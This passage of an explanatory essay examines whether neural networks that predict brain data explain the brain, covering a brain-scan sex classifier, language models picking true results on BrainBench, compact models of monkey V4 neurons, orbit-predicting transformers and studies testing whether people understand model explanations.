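The team used an attribution method called integrated gradients, which changes a neutral input into the real scan in small steps and scores each part of the scan by adding up how much it changes the network's output at each step. The regions with the highest scores included the precuneus, the posterior cingulate cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. All three belong to the default mode network, a set of regions involved in thinking about oneself. The striatum and the limbic network, which are involved in learning and reward, also scored highly.

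Other studies partly agree. In *Reproducible sex differences in personalised functional network topography in youth*, which examined 6,437 young people, the default mode network's layout was among those that differed most between the sexes. But in *Brain functional connectivity, but not neuroanatomy, captures the interrelationship*, a study of 3,129 preadolescents, visual networks contributed most to the predictions, ahead of the default mode network. The studies differ in age group and method, which may fully explain the disagreement.

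Such explanations can recover part of what a network uses, as the altered synapse images did. Lockhart and colleagues therefore go too far when they object to them in principle, arguing that a phenomenon either needs a deep network with millions of weights or has a form that scientists can learn from, but not both. They are more convincing when they object that the highlighted regions take part in so many mental functions that neuroscientists learn little from a list of them.

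#### Head movement and brain size

People's movements in the scanner change the signal. In *Reproducible Effects of Sex and Acquisition Order on Multiple Global Signal Metrics*, Chase, Hafeman and colleagues found that men and women differ in rapid head movements and in the average signal of the whole brain. A network could use either difference as a shortcut for telling men's scans from women's.

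According to Dolan, Ryali's team anticipated this objection and checked for head movement, using other ways of removing artefacts and other maps of the brain regions. The study of preadolescents also found that boys and girls moved differently. When the study adjusted for average movement and stage of puberty, a simpler classifier still labelled 85% of new participants correctly, with an AUC of 0.92. Movement is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although an average does not capture every difference in how people move.

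Brain size is a more serious problem. Men's brains are larger on average, and size affects how regions connect. Lockhart and colleagues write that Ryali's team mentioned total brain volume in its introduction but never analysed it. They cite earlier research on the same data in which the accuracy of sex classification depended on brain size, even when the classification used measures of brain activity.

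More recent evidence partly answers them. Liu, Mahony and colleagues (2026), in *Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior*, analysed over 700 hours of scans from 978 people doing seven tasks. They found reproducible sex differences in activation across 85% of the cortex, and these did not correspond to the differences in brain volume. Brain size alone would not easily explain that pattern. But the participants were doing tasks, and the result does not show how accurate the Stanford network would be for men and women with brains of equal size.

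#### From a classifier to biology

The Stanford team wrote that its findings underscore "the crucial role of sex as a biological determinant in human brain organization" (quoted in GEN's *AI finds women and men differ with respect to brain organization*). It also claimed to have refuted the hypothesis that brains lie on a continuum between male and female (quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *New brain research confirms that gender differences are hardwired*).

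A network could classify men's and women's brains accurately even if they lay on a continuum. Suppose that men average 176 cm in height and women 163 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm in each group. A rule that labels everyone taller than 169.5 cm as a man would be right for 82% of people, even though height varies continuously and the groups overlap. The paper also included a plot in which men and women formed two separate clusters. Lockhart and colleagues object that the plot showed only measures derived by the network, which the team had selected because they differed greatly between the sexes in the same sample. They argue that such a separation is trivial when a network has millions of weights and the sample has only 1,500 people.

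A classifier also cannot show where a difference comes from. The researchers noted that their work does not address whether the differences arise early in life, from hormones or from social circumstances, according to Stanford Medicine (2024). By the age of 20, all of these could have contributed. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of MRI-based sex differences* found little evidence of sex differences in brain activity before birth. One of the nine studies it covered distinguished male from female fetuses with 73% accuracy, but the connections it relied on differed from those in another study.

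Researchers have since described a pattern that people can understand. *Generalizable sex differences in functional brain organization follow the cortical hierarchy* (Luo, Hettwer et al., 2026) compared 3,355 people aged 5 to 23 from four datasets. Males had stronger connections between brain networks, and females had stronger connections within them, especially in the default mode network. This fits the Stanford team's list of regions and gives neuroscientists a specific difference to investigate, but it does not show that the Stanford AI model relies on that difference.

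### Picking the true result of an experiment

A language model's training data can include a large part of the scientific literature. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested whether this lets a model predict the results of experiments. They took 200 abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each, keeping the background and methods but changing the result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task, called BrainBench, is to pick the original.

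Fifteen language models averaged 81.4% correct, while 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. The 20% of experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about a given abstract averaged 66.2%. Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as larger ones.

#### How the program reads the choice

The models did not answer a question in words. A program ran each model on both versions and calculated how surprising each text was to it, a measure called perplexity:

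perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each word, or piece of a word, based on the text before it. Suppose the words in a four-word text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. Its perplexity is about 2.1. If the second word in the altered version has a probability of 0.1 and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity is about 3.0. The program picks the version with the lower perplexity.

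The output is just two perplexities, so it includes no reason for this choice. A researcher could list the words that contributed most to the difference between them, but the list, like a saliency map, would show only where to look. A chatbot could write a post-hoc explanation, but it might have nothing to do with the perplexities. Luo and colleagues suspect that the predictions draw on many weak signals from across neuroscience, which no short argument could reproduce. They expect human experts to supply the explanations.

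The models were right more often when the difference between the two perplexities was large, so the size of that difference helps indicate when to trust their choice. The experts' confidence was informative too. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a way to combine the two kinds of judgement, and Luo and colleagues report that such combinations do better on BrainBench than people or models alone.

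The team also further trained one of the models, Mistral-7B, on neuroscience papers published in 100 journals between 2002 and 2022. The resulting model, BrainGPT, improved on the original by 3%.

#### Memory, surface cues or neuroscience?

A model could score well if the abstracts were in its training data. The team checked for a sign of memorisation, which is text that is hard to compress but that the model predicts easily. Lincoln's Gettysburg Address showed this sign, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. The test is not conclusive, because scientific articles that were definitely in the training data did not show it either. Better evidence against memorisation is that a small model also beat the experts after the team trained it from scratch on neuroscience papers, without preprints or any BrainBench abstracts.

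The altered versions could contain other clues, such as an awkward phrase or a conclusion that no longer fits the result. GPT-4, the language model that wrote another 100 test cases, made such mistakes in early attempts, and the team warned it in its instructions about edits that contradict the conclusion. People checked all the cases, but a model might detect inconsistencies that they missed.

To test for clues in the wording alone, the researchers gave the models only the sentences with the altered results. The models did much worse, so they were using the rest of the abstract. They also did worse when the surrounding sentences came from other abstracts in the same subfield. These tests rule out awkward wording as the main explanation, but the models could still have been noticing a mismatch between the result and the conclusion, since that would also require the rest of the abstract.

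The difficulty of an abstract for models correlated only weakly with its difficulty for people (0.15), compared with a correlation of 0.75 between one model and another. However, each abstract received only about five human answers, so the estimates of human difficulty are rough, which lowers the correlation.

A later study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), makes it less likely that the models reason from method to result as a scientist would. It tested models trained on scientific text in reverse order, so that an abstract's conclusion came before its methods, and they also did very well on BrainBench. The paper concludes that language models are general machines for learning patterns and don't need input structured like human language. The patterns could still be more than superficial, since a text contains the same facts in either direction.

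Even if a model has learned real regularities, they may be regularities in what neuroscientists tend to publish. If journals prefer results that fit existing theories, a model can pick the original abstract by choosing the more conventional finding. BrainBench counts the published result as correct whether or not other laboratories could repeat it.

### How well can people check the answers?

| Prediction | Source of the right answer | How to check a new prediction |
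|---|---|---|
| A fly neuron's transmitter | Laboratory tests of the cell type | Run the same tests, which can take weeks |
| A person's sex from a brain scan | Known before the scan | No new test needed |
| The result of an experiment | The published abstract | Run the experiment, and ideally repeat it |

The fly predictions are useful even if nobody ever explains them. Biologists wanted to know which transmitters the neurons use, and they can test any prediction that an important conclusion depends on.

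Sex is the easiest prediction to check, but it can be determined without a brain scan. The Stanford network is therefore of scientific interest only for what it might reveal about brains. Its accuracy cannot confirm the explanation of how it makes its predictions, which is the least certain part of the study.

Researchers could use predictions of experimental results to decide which studies to run. Luo and colleagues warn that scientists might then abandon a study when a model gives the expected result a low probability. If they did, nobody would discover when the model was wrong.

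### The four questions

**Can experts do the task themselves?** Specialists cannot reliably name a fly neuron's transmitter from electron-microscope images. Measuring the three known cues would probably beat guessing but be much less accurate than the network. Neuroscientists can predict sex from brain scans with simple statistics, but less accurately than the Stanford network does on familiar data. They also pick an experiment's true result more often than chance, but less often than the language models do.

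Researchers know only some of the features that each network's output depends on. In the fly synapse images, they have identified the cleft, the vesicles and the T-bar, and have shown that more cues remain to be found. For the network that predicts sex, they have a list of brain regions but do not know how much the prediction depends on brain size. They know that the language models that predict experimental results use the whole abstract, but not which patterns in the literature matter.

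In all three cases, nobody knows how the system combines the information it uses. Researchers can follow only the final steps, in which a program takes the most common prediction across a neuron's synapses or compares two perplexities.

Researchers have not explained why those features go with the outcomes. Eckstein and colleagues write that biologists do not understand how a fly synapse's appearance relates to the neurotransmitter it releases. The differences between men's and women's scans may come from biology, experience or the measurement itself, and researchers have not separated these causes. A language model may choose correctly on BrainBench because of regularities in how the brain works or in how neuroscientists publish, and its score cannot be used to distinguish the two.

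## Does a network that predicts neurons explain the brain?

Besides training networks to classify brain data, neuroscientists train them to imitate neurons. Such a network takes the image an animal is looking at and predicts how strongly each recorded neuron will respond. Some are accurate enough for researchers to run experiments on the model instead of the animal. But a model with millions of weights may be as hard to understand as the neurons it imitates, so it is unclear whether it explains anything about the brain.

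### How a network learns to predict neurons

In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) showed monkeys many images, each for a tenth of a second, and counted the electrical pulses, or spikes, that each recorded neuron fired in response. They then trained a network to predict these counts.

Most networks of this kind are convolutional, which means that they slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, and later filters do the same with the maps of earlier ones. A final step, the readout, turns the maps into a prediction for one neuron. In Cowley's version, each map gets a weight and so does each position:

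predicted response = sum over filters k of [weight of k × sum over positions p of (weight of p × output of k at p)]

All the maps share the same position weights, which keeps the readout small. With 100 filters and a grid of 28 by 28 positions, the readout has 884 weights. A separate weight for every filter at every position would take 78,400, far too many to fit from a few thousand images.

Researchers can get the filters in two ways. In the task-driven approach, they take a network trained for another purpose, such as naming the objects in photographs, and fit only the readout to the neurons. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues drew attention to this approach in 2014. They found that the better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the monkey's visual system. The network's middle layers predicted neurons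 in V4, an intermediate stage. These results were surprising because nobody had trained the filters on neurons.

In the data-driven approach, researchers train the filters on the recordings themselves. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) describes both this and the task-driven approach for V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Older models still predicted V1 responses to natural images poorly. With larger sets of recordings, data-driven models have begun to overtake task-driven ones.

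### Correcting the score for noise

A neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same image, and no model of the image can predict these differences. Researchers therefore show each test image several times, average the responses and work out the best score that a perfect model could get. If S is how much the neuron's true average response varies between images, N is how much its response varies between repeats of one image, and K is the number of repeats, then

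highest possible share of variance explained = S / (S + N/K)

Suppose S is 4 and N is 12. With four repeats, the ceiling is 4/7, or 0.57. A model that explains 40% of the variance in the averaged responses has a corrected score of 0.40/0.57, or 0.70. With twelve repeats, the ceiling rises to 0.80 and the same model explains 56%, so its corrected score is still 0.70.

Researchers commonly estimate the ceiling by splitting the repeats into two halves and measuring how well one half predicts the other. Each half is noisier than the full average, so this estimate is too low, which makes the corrected score too high. Cowley and colleagues used a newer formula that avoids this bias.

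The correction also does not help with neurons that researchers leave out. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes recordings of 29,608 neurons in mouse V1 but analyzes only the 14,504 that responded reliably to the test images. A high score for these neurons does not show how well the model would predict the responses of the rest.

### A model of the mouse visual cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built a model from recordings of neural activity in mice that watched videos while standing or walking on a treadmill. The model has four parts. One calculates what the mouse could see from its eye position, and another represents the mouse's state from its running speed and pupil size. The largest part, the core, processes the video, and a readout then predicts each neuron's activity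 over time.

The team trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. It then froze the core and fitted only the other three parts to new mice. With less than 30 minutes of video for each new mouse, the median score was above 0.65. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The scores are noise-corrected correlations, so 0.65 means the model explains about 42% of the variance that a perfect model could.

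The model also predicted responses to kinds of images absent from its training. The researchers had trained it only on natural videos, and they tested it on still photographs, drifting stripes, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. For the drifting stripes, the score passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching natural video, while models trained from scratch again needed more than an hour. A model that had only memorised typical responses to natural scenes would be unlikely to do this.

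Wang and colleagues then repeated a classic experiment on the model. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference in the model, the preferred angle typically differed by 4 degrees from the one measured in the animal. With a looser threshold, which included 43% of neurons, the typical difference was 7 degrees.

The model also contained information about anatomy. Each neuron's readout has 512 weights that describe which features the neuron responds to. The team calculated these weights for neurons in a mouse whose visual cortex other researchers later mapped with an electron microscope. A simple classifier used the weights to identify a neuron's visual area with 68% accuracy (chance is 25%) and its cell type, out of 11, with 32% accuracy (chance is 9%). Adding the weights to a classifier that already used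 each neuron's depth significantly improved its predictions. The team needed this test because cell types lie at different depths and recording quality also varies with depth, so the weights might have revealed only the depth.

These results show that the model captures real facts about neurons, including some it was never trained to predict, but they do not show how the neurons produce their responses. Researchers can test the model with millions of images, but this only produces more predictions from a network whose inner steps are still hard to understand.

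### Shrinking the models

A large model may be more complicated than the neurons require. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* reports that very deep networks predict mouse neurons no better than shallow ones. In *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020) objected that models with hundreds of filters made it hard to describe a monkey V4 neuron in terms of a few filters, and they proposed compressing the models.

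Cowley's team went much further. Its work appeared in *Nature* in February 2026 as Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*. The 2023 preprint sets out the method in detail:

1. The team trained a large model on about 78,000 images shown to three monkeys over 44 recording sessions. It passed each image through part of ResNet50, a network trained to recognise objects, then through a group of further networks whose predictions it averaged.
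2. It ran this large model on 12 million photographs and trained a much smaller network, with five layers, to give the same answers. Engineers call this distillation.
3. It removed the filters that contributed least, retrained the network, and stopped when accuracy had fallen by 5%.

The result is a separate compact model for each neuron. Each is a surrogate model, which is a simpler, more readable model fitted to imitate an opaque one. The table gives the preprint's median scores on new recordings, as the share of explainable variance.

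| Model | Number of weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Large data-driven model | 60 million | 0.60 |
| ResNet50, the best task-driven model | about 6 million | 0.45 |
| Compact model | about 12,000 | 0.55 |

The compact models keep about 92% of the large model's accuracy with one five-thousandth of the weights. The *Nature* version reports the same reduction with "comparable accuracy", and says that models of V1 and IT can also be made much smaller. The preprint's claim that the large model beats task-driven models by 50% holds for typical ones, which score about 0.40, but the large model's lead over ResNet50 is about a third.

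A small network can imitate a V4 neuron with few weights, but training it takes a great deal of data. When Cowley and colleagues trained the five-layer network directly on their recordings, it scored only 0.11. They first had to build the opaque model to get enough training examples for the readable one.

#### Tests on living neurons

The team also used the compact models to choose images for later recording sessions. For each of 78 neurons in two monkeys, it searched 500,000 photographs for the one that the model predicted would excite the neuron most. The neurons responded about 2.4 times as strongly to these photographs as to random ones, and about 2.5 times as strongly to images that a program generated to excite them.

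In a finer test, a program made barely noticeable changes to photographs. The neurons' responses rose by 84% on average when the model predicted a rise, and fell by 33% when it predicted a fall. Since there are countless ways to alter a photograph slightly, this is good evidence that the models capture what the neurons respond to. The models were less reliable on artificial images. They predicted that these would excite the neurons more than the best photographs, but both generally excited them about equally.

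#### How one model detects dots

A compact model has about 160 filters, few enough to print in a single diagram. Cowley and colleagues compared the models and found that the first three layers had many filters, which were similar across models. The fourth layer had far fewer, and there each model combined the shared features in its own way. The team calls this the consolidation step.

The researchers trained one network in which every neuron used the same filters in the first three layers, to check how much the models could share. Ten filters per layer were enough to beat ResNet50, and adding more than about 50 helped little. The researchers infer that V4 neurons with very different preferences can draw on the same early neurons and do not each need a dedicated circuit.

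The researchers then studied one model that responded most strongly to a few small dots. They found none of the dot-shaped filters they had expected, so they removed filters to see whether the model still distinguished small dots from large ones. In the third layer, removing about 40 of the 54 filters together had little effect. They examined six of the filters that mattered. Four responded to the curved corners of a dot, one for each corner, and the other two responded to long edges and reduced the output.

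- A tiny dot produces too little activity to matter.
- A small dot excites all four corner filters at nearly the same place, so their outputs add up, and it has no long edges to reduce the total.
- A large dot also excites the corner filters, but at places too far apart to add up, and its long edges reduce the output.

This fully explains how the model tells small dots from large ones. The retina researchers had a list of features, and the fly researchers knew that three features affected their network's answer, but here someone can follow the steps from the features to the output. The other filters may handle backgrounds, textures or the number of dots, so the six filters don't account for everything the model does.

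### The planets and the law of gravity

Neuroscientists cannot check whether a compact model works as the neuron does, because they do not know how the neuron works. Such a check is possible for planets, because physicists know the laws that govern their motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variance in the positions in solar systems it was not trained on.

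The team then tested whether the network had learned anything like gravity. In Newton's law, the force between the sun and a planet depends on their masses and the distance between them. A network that already relied on these quantities should need little extra training to predict the force. The researchers trained it on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but its predictions for the rest were poor.

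They next trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied it to five separate samples of systems. For each sample, a program searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions.

| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
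| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law for every sample. That model had some advantage, because a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could learn little about that mass from the positions alone. But the transformer could have calculated the distance from the positions, and three of the five formulas leave the distance out.

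Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb rather than one law. They found something similar with networks trained on the board game Othello. When they had one reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. It had kept enough information about the board to predict the next move, but not all of it.

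#### Why the network missed the law

A later study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the failure came partly from the design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting numbers, so the network had to learn which bins were close together in space. Liu's team found that the trained network had only partly learned this. In its internal map, for example, a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. Without an accurate map, the network could not calculate distances well.

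Liu and colleagues gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. It formed an internal representation of force only when they also limited it to the most recent positions. Simple mechanics shows why this helps. Over a short time step,

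next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. A network given only the latest two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, while a network given a long stretch of the orbit can extend the ellipse without computing a force.

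Both methods can predict the same path, so a network's accuracy at predicting positions cannot show which one it uses. The researchers got the Newtonian version by adding the assumption that the next state depends only on the immediate past, which they already knew was true of planets. Neuroscientists who model V4 often do not know which assumptions of this kind are right.

*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay on the neuroscience site The Transmitter, argues that a good theory compresses many observations into a short description that people can hold in their heads. It says that Newton barely improved on the accuracy of earlier astronomers, but that his single law also covered tides and falling apples. By this standard, the compact models are only partway to a theory. A model of one neuron has 12,000 weights, while Hodgkin and Huxley's classic theory of the nerve impulse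 has four variables.

### A test on a computer chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) took a machine that engineers fully understand and asked whether the methods of neuroscience would reveal how it works. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had already photographed the chip, mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. This gave Jonas and Kording a perfect predictive model of the chip and complete access to its parts.

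They also knew what a good explanation would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. The circuit that adds is made of simple logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

The methods of neuroscience did not recover this description. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording also removed transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two of the games. A transistor that mattered only for Donkey Kong carries out some basic operation that the game happens to need, but someone who did not know the chip might conclude that it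 was a Donkey Kong transistor.

Cowley's team also removed parts of its model one at a time, so it could have made the same mistake. But the team tested a single function, the response to dots of different sizes, and then followed the signals through the filters. Jonas and Kording write that removing parts of their chip might have been more informative if they could have made it repeat one operation. Isolating a function this way is much easier in a readable model than in a living brain.

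The chip is an imperfect stand-in for the brain, because engineers designed it in distinct levels and evolution may not have built the brain that way. Jonas and Kording argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small and contains no randomness. Their study is strong evidence that an accurate simulation and unlimited data do not amount to an explanation, but weaker evidence about what an explanation of the brain would have to look like.

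### Does explaining the model explain the world?

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations cannot close the gap on their own, even if both become perfect. Reliability compares a model's predictions with the world, and faithfulness compares an explanation with the model. Neither compares how the model works with how the world works, so even together they cannot show that the model works the way the world does.

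Oh and Jin develop the argument through three cases. In the first, a network relies on a shortcut that fails at other hospitals. The COVID-19 detectors, for example, relied on markers on the X-rays. When researchers swapped the markers between images, the output changed, so the explanation that pointed to the markers was faithful.

In the second case, the shortcut works everywhere researchers can test it. Suppose that in every hospital, sick patients lie in one position and healthy patients in another. A network that detects the position and a network that detects the disease will then make identical predictions, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. A sick patient lying in the healthy patients' position would, but researchers have to create such a case or know where to look for one. That requires knowledge about patients that neither network's score contains.

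In the third case, there is no shortcut and the model is right about every possible input. Two such models can still produce the same answers in different ways, as the rule and the three-neuron network did in the clinic example. At most one of them works in the same way as the world. A scientist who has that one will draw a true conclusion from a faithful explanation of it, but only by luck, because the other model would have received the same two scores.

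One reply is that researchers can build the right structure into the model. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but point out that the structure then comes from the researchers' assumption. Liu's orbit network is an example, since it learned forces after the researchers had limited its input.

The argument's logic is hard to fault, but it applies to more than networks. Any theory judged only by its predictions could have a rival that predicts the same things. Scientists normally deal with this by testing a theory's parts separately, and Oh and Jin agree that such evidence can turn a description of a model into a serious hypothesis. They object only to inferring how something works directly from the two scores.

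#### The dot detector as a hypothesis

The compact models are a good test of this argument because the explanation of the dot detector is almost perfectly faithful. The researchers could inspect every filter instead of relying on a saliency map. Reliability is lower, since the median compact model leaves about 45% of the explainable variance unexplained.

Even perfect reliability would not show that a V4 neuron detects dots the way the compact model does. The team chose a network with five layers, which need not correspond to five stages in the brain. It also trained the compact models to copy the large model's answers, so nothing in the training made them work the way neurons do. The preprint suggests that adding mechanisms known from biology, such as feedback connections, might give even smaller models. Those models would make much the same predictions using different mechanisms.

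Cowley and colleagues present the dot detector as a hypothesis about a circuit. It predicts that a dot-selective V4 neuron receives excitation from neurons that respond to curved corners and inhibition from neurons that respond to long edges. Researchers could look for these connections by tracing the wiring. They could also silence the inhibitory neurons, which should make the V4 neuron respond more strongly to large dots. If it did not, that would be evidence against the hypothesis, however well the model predicted the original recordings.

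#### Sullivan and outside evidence

Much of this fits Sullivan's view that the main obstacle is missing evidence for the link between model and world. The experiments with specially chosen images provide some of that evidence, because they show that the compact models and the real neurons respond most strongly to the same things. They do not show whether the steps between image and response are also the same. Shrinking the model could not show this either, because it added no new information about the brain.

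In a 2024 paper that Oh and Jin discuss, Sullivan goes further and argues that a machine learning model can be useful to science without resembling its target at all, if scientists can justify how they translate facts about the model into claims about the world. The mouse model supports this view. Electron microscopy confirms that its readout weights help predict a neuron's cell type, whether or not its core works like a mouse's brain.

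But opacity still matters in practice. The 60-million-weight model predicted V4 neurons slightly better than the compact ones, but it didn't show researchers which particular connection to look for. They could collect evidence about corners and edges only after they had a model small enough to understand.

#### Chirimuuta's trade-off

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2021) that neuroscientists face a trade-off between prediction and understanding. She draws on models of the motor cortex and the visual system, and holds that the models that predict best are less helpful for understanding the brain. On her account, understanding often comes from simplified models that are not literally true, so a more accurate model can be less useful for understanding.

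Choosing the compact models over ResNet50 involved no such trade-off, because they were about 500 times smaller and also predicted V4 neurons better. They scored only 0.05 lower than the large data-driven model. Much of the apparent trade-off in V4 had come from using networks larger than the task required.

Putting a compact model into words involves the same trade-off. The account with four corners and two edges is easy to understand because it covers one preference of one model and leaves out most of the filters. Adding the rest would make the account more accurate but soon too long to follow. Cowley and colleagues would also need a similar analysis for every other kind of neuron, because the models differ most in the consolidation step, where each neuron gets its particular preference.

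## How is it tested whether people understand a model?

Cowley's account of the dot detector takes only a few sentences, but people may not be able to use even a short explanation. To find out, researchers have to test people. They can compare experts with the model on the same task, ask people to predict the model's output, or teach people something the model has learned and see whether they improve. People can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

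### Comparing experts with the model

On BrainBench, neuroscience experts picked the true abstract 63% of the time and language models 81%. A gap like this shows that the experts lack a skill, not that the model is impossible to explain, because the experts may not know what to look for. For example, ophthalmologists could not tell men's retinas from women's until 15 minutes of training raised their score to 66%.

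A performance gap between machines and people may not involve anything that needs explaining. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives three possible reasons why a machine outperforms people: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. Early chess engines relied on computing power, using human knowledge of the game but examining far more continuations than a person could. Grandmasters could not match these engines, but the engines' makers knew the rules the programs followed.

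Experts can score as well as a model on a test without understanding the model. The gap between their scores and the model's depends on who takes the test, how long they have and whether they have practised, so it is most useful as a baseline. If experts catch up with the model after someone explains it to them, the explanation has probably taught them something.

### Predicting the model's output

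Simulatability is how well people can predict a model's output. To find out what an explanation contributes, researchers subtract one score from another:

effect of the explanation = accuracy with it − accuracy without it

Accuracy here means how often people's predictions match the model's decisions, even when those decisions are wrong. If people correctly predict 70% of the decisions of a model that approves or refuses loans without an explanation, and 78% with one, the explanation adds 8 percentage points to their accuracy.

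When a model has two possible outputs, guessing would give a score of 50%. If people either know the answer or guess, a score of 70% means that they knew it in 40% of cases and guessed correctly in half of the rest. A score of 78% means that they knew it in 56% of cases. With four possible outputs, the same scores would mean that they knew it in 60% and 71% of cases. The same 8-point difference in scores can therefore represent different amounts of learning.

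The 8 points may also be luck. With 100 answers in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.78 × 0.22/100) = 0.062

or 6.2 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −4 to 20 points, so the explanation may be useless. Researchers would need about 230 answers in each condition to rule out zero, and more in practice, because answers from the same person are not independent.

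People may also predict the right answer instead of the model's answer. If the model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the subject but nothing about the model can predict 90% of its outputs.

Even a perfect score would not show that people know how a model works inside. In the clinic example, the doctor with the rule on a card could predict every output of the three-neuron network without knowing how it works inside.

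#### A controlled test of five explanation methods

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course to predict the outputs of neural networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so students gained nothing by guessing the right answer instead of the network's.

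The study used two kinds of test:

- In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions.
- In counterfactual simulation, students saw a case, the network's output and an altered version of the case, and predicted the output for the altered version. They then did this again with an explanation of the original output.

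The table shows the students' average accuracy before they saw explanations, and the change in percentage points afterwards. The columns for film reviews and income records cover both kinds of test, and the other two columns group the same answers by kind of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
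| LIME: weights for the most important words or facts | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor: a rule under which the output rarely changes | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype: a similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary: small edits that reverse the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite: all four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes, those for LIME on income records and for the prototype method in counterfactual tests, were statistically significant at the 5% level. About one in 20 would reach that level by chance even if no explanation helped. Some of the improvement may also come from practice, since no group repeated the tests without explanations.

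But the study does not show that explanations are useless either. It collected 2,166 answers, but each figure in the table is based on only about 180 to 320 of them, so the margins of error are 8 to 13 points. A true gain of 8 points would be compatible with 18 of the 20 results.

In one case where the explanations failed, the network classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the altered version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the output changed to negative. Anchor's rule depended only on the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME had given all three changed words tiny weights, which suggested that the output would stay the same. Only 7 of 13 answers were right. To predict what a change will do, people need to know which features are necessary for the output, and neither explanation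 identified them.

#### Images and language models

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test of saliency maps and other attributions for image classifiers, with over a thousand people online. The maps helped people spot a classifier that relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves, and learn how another told leaves apart. They did not help people predict a classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs. A map can show that a network relies on the snow instead of the animal, but it is less useful when the network relies on the right object and still gets it wrong.

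Recent studies examine language models, which can write explanations of their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a before-and-after design like Hase and Bansal's, but both people and language models make the predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares models' explanations of their own answers with attributions put into words. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) found that explanations help more on tasks that need a skill than on those that need knowledge.

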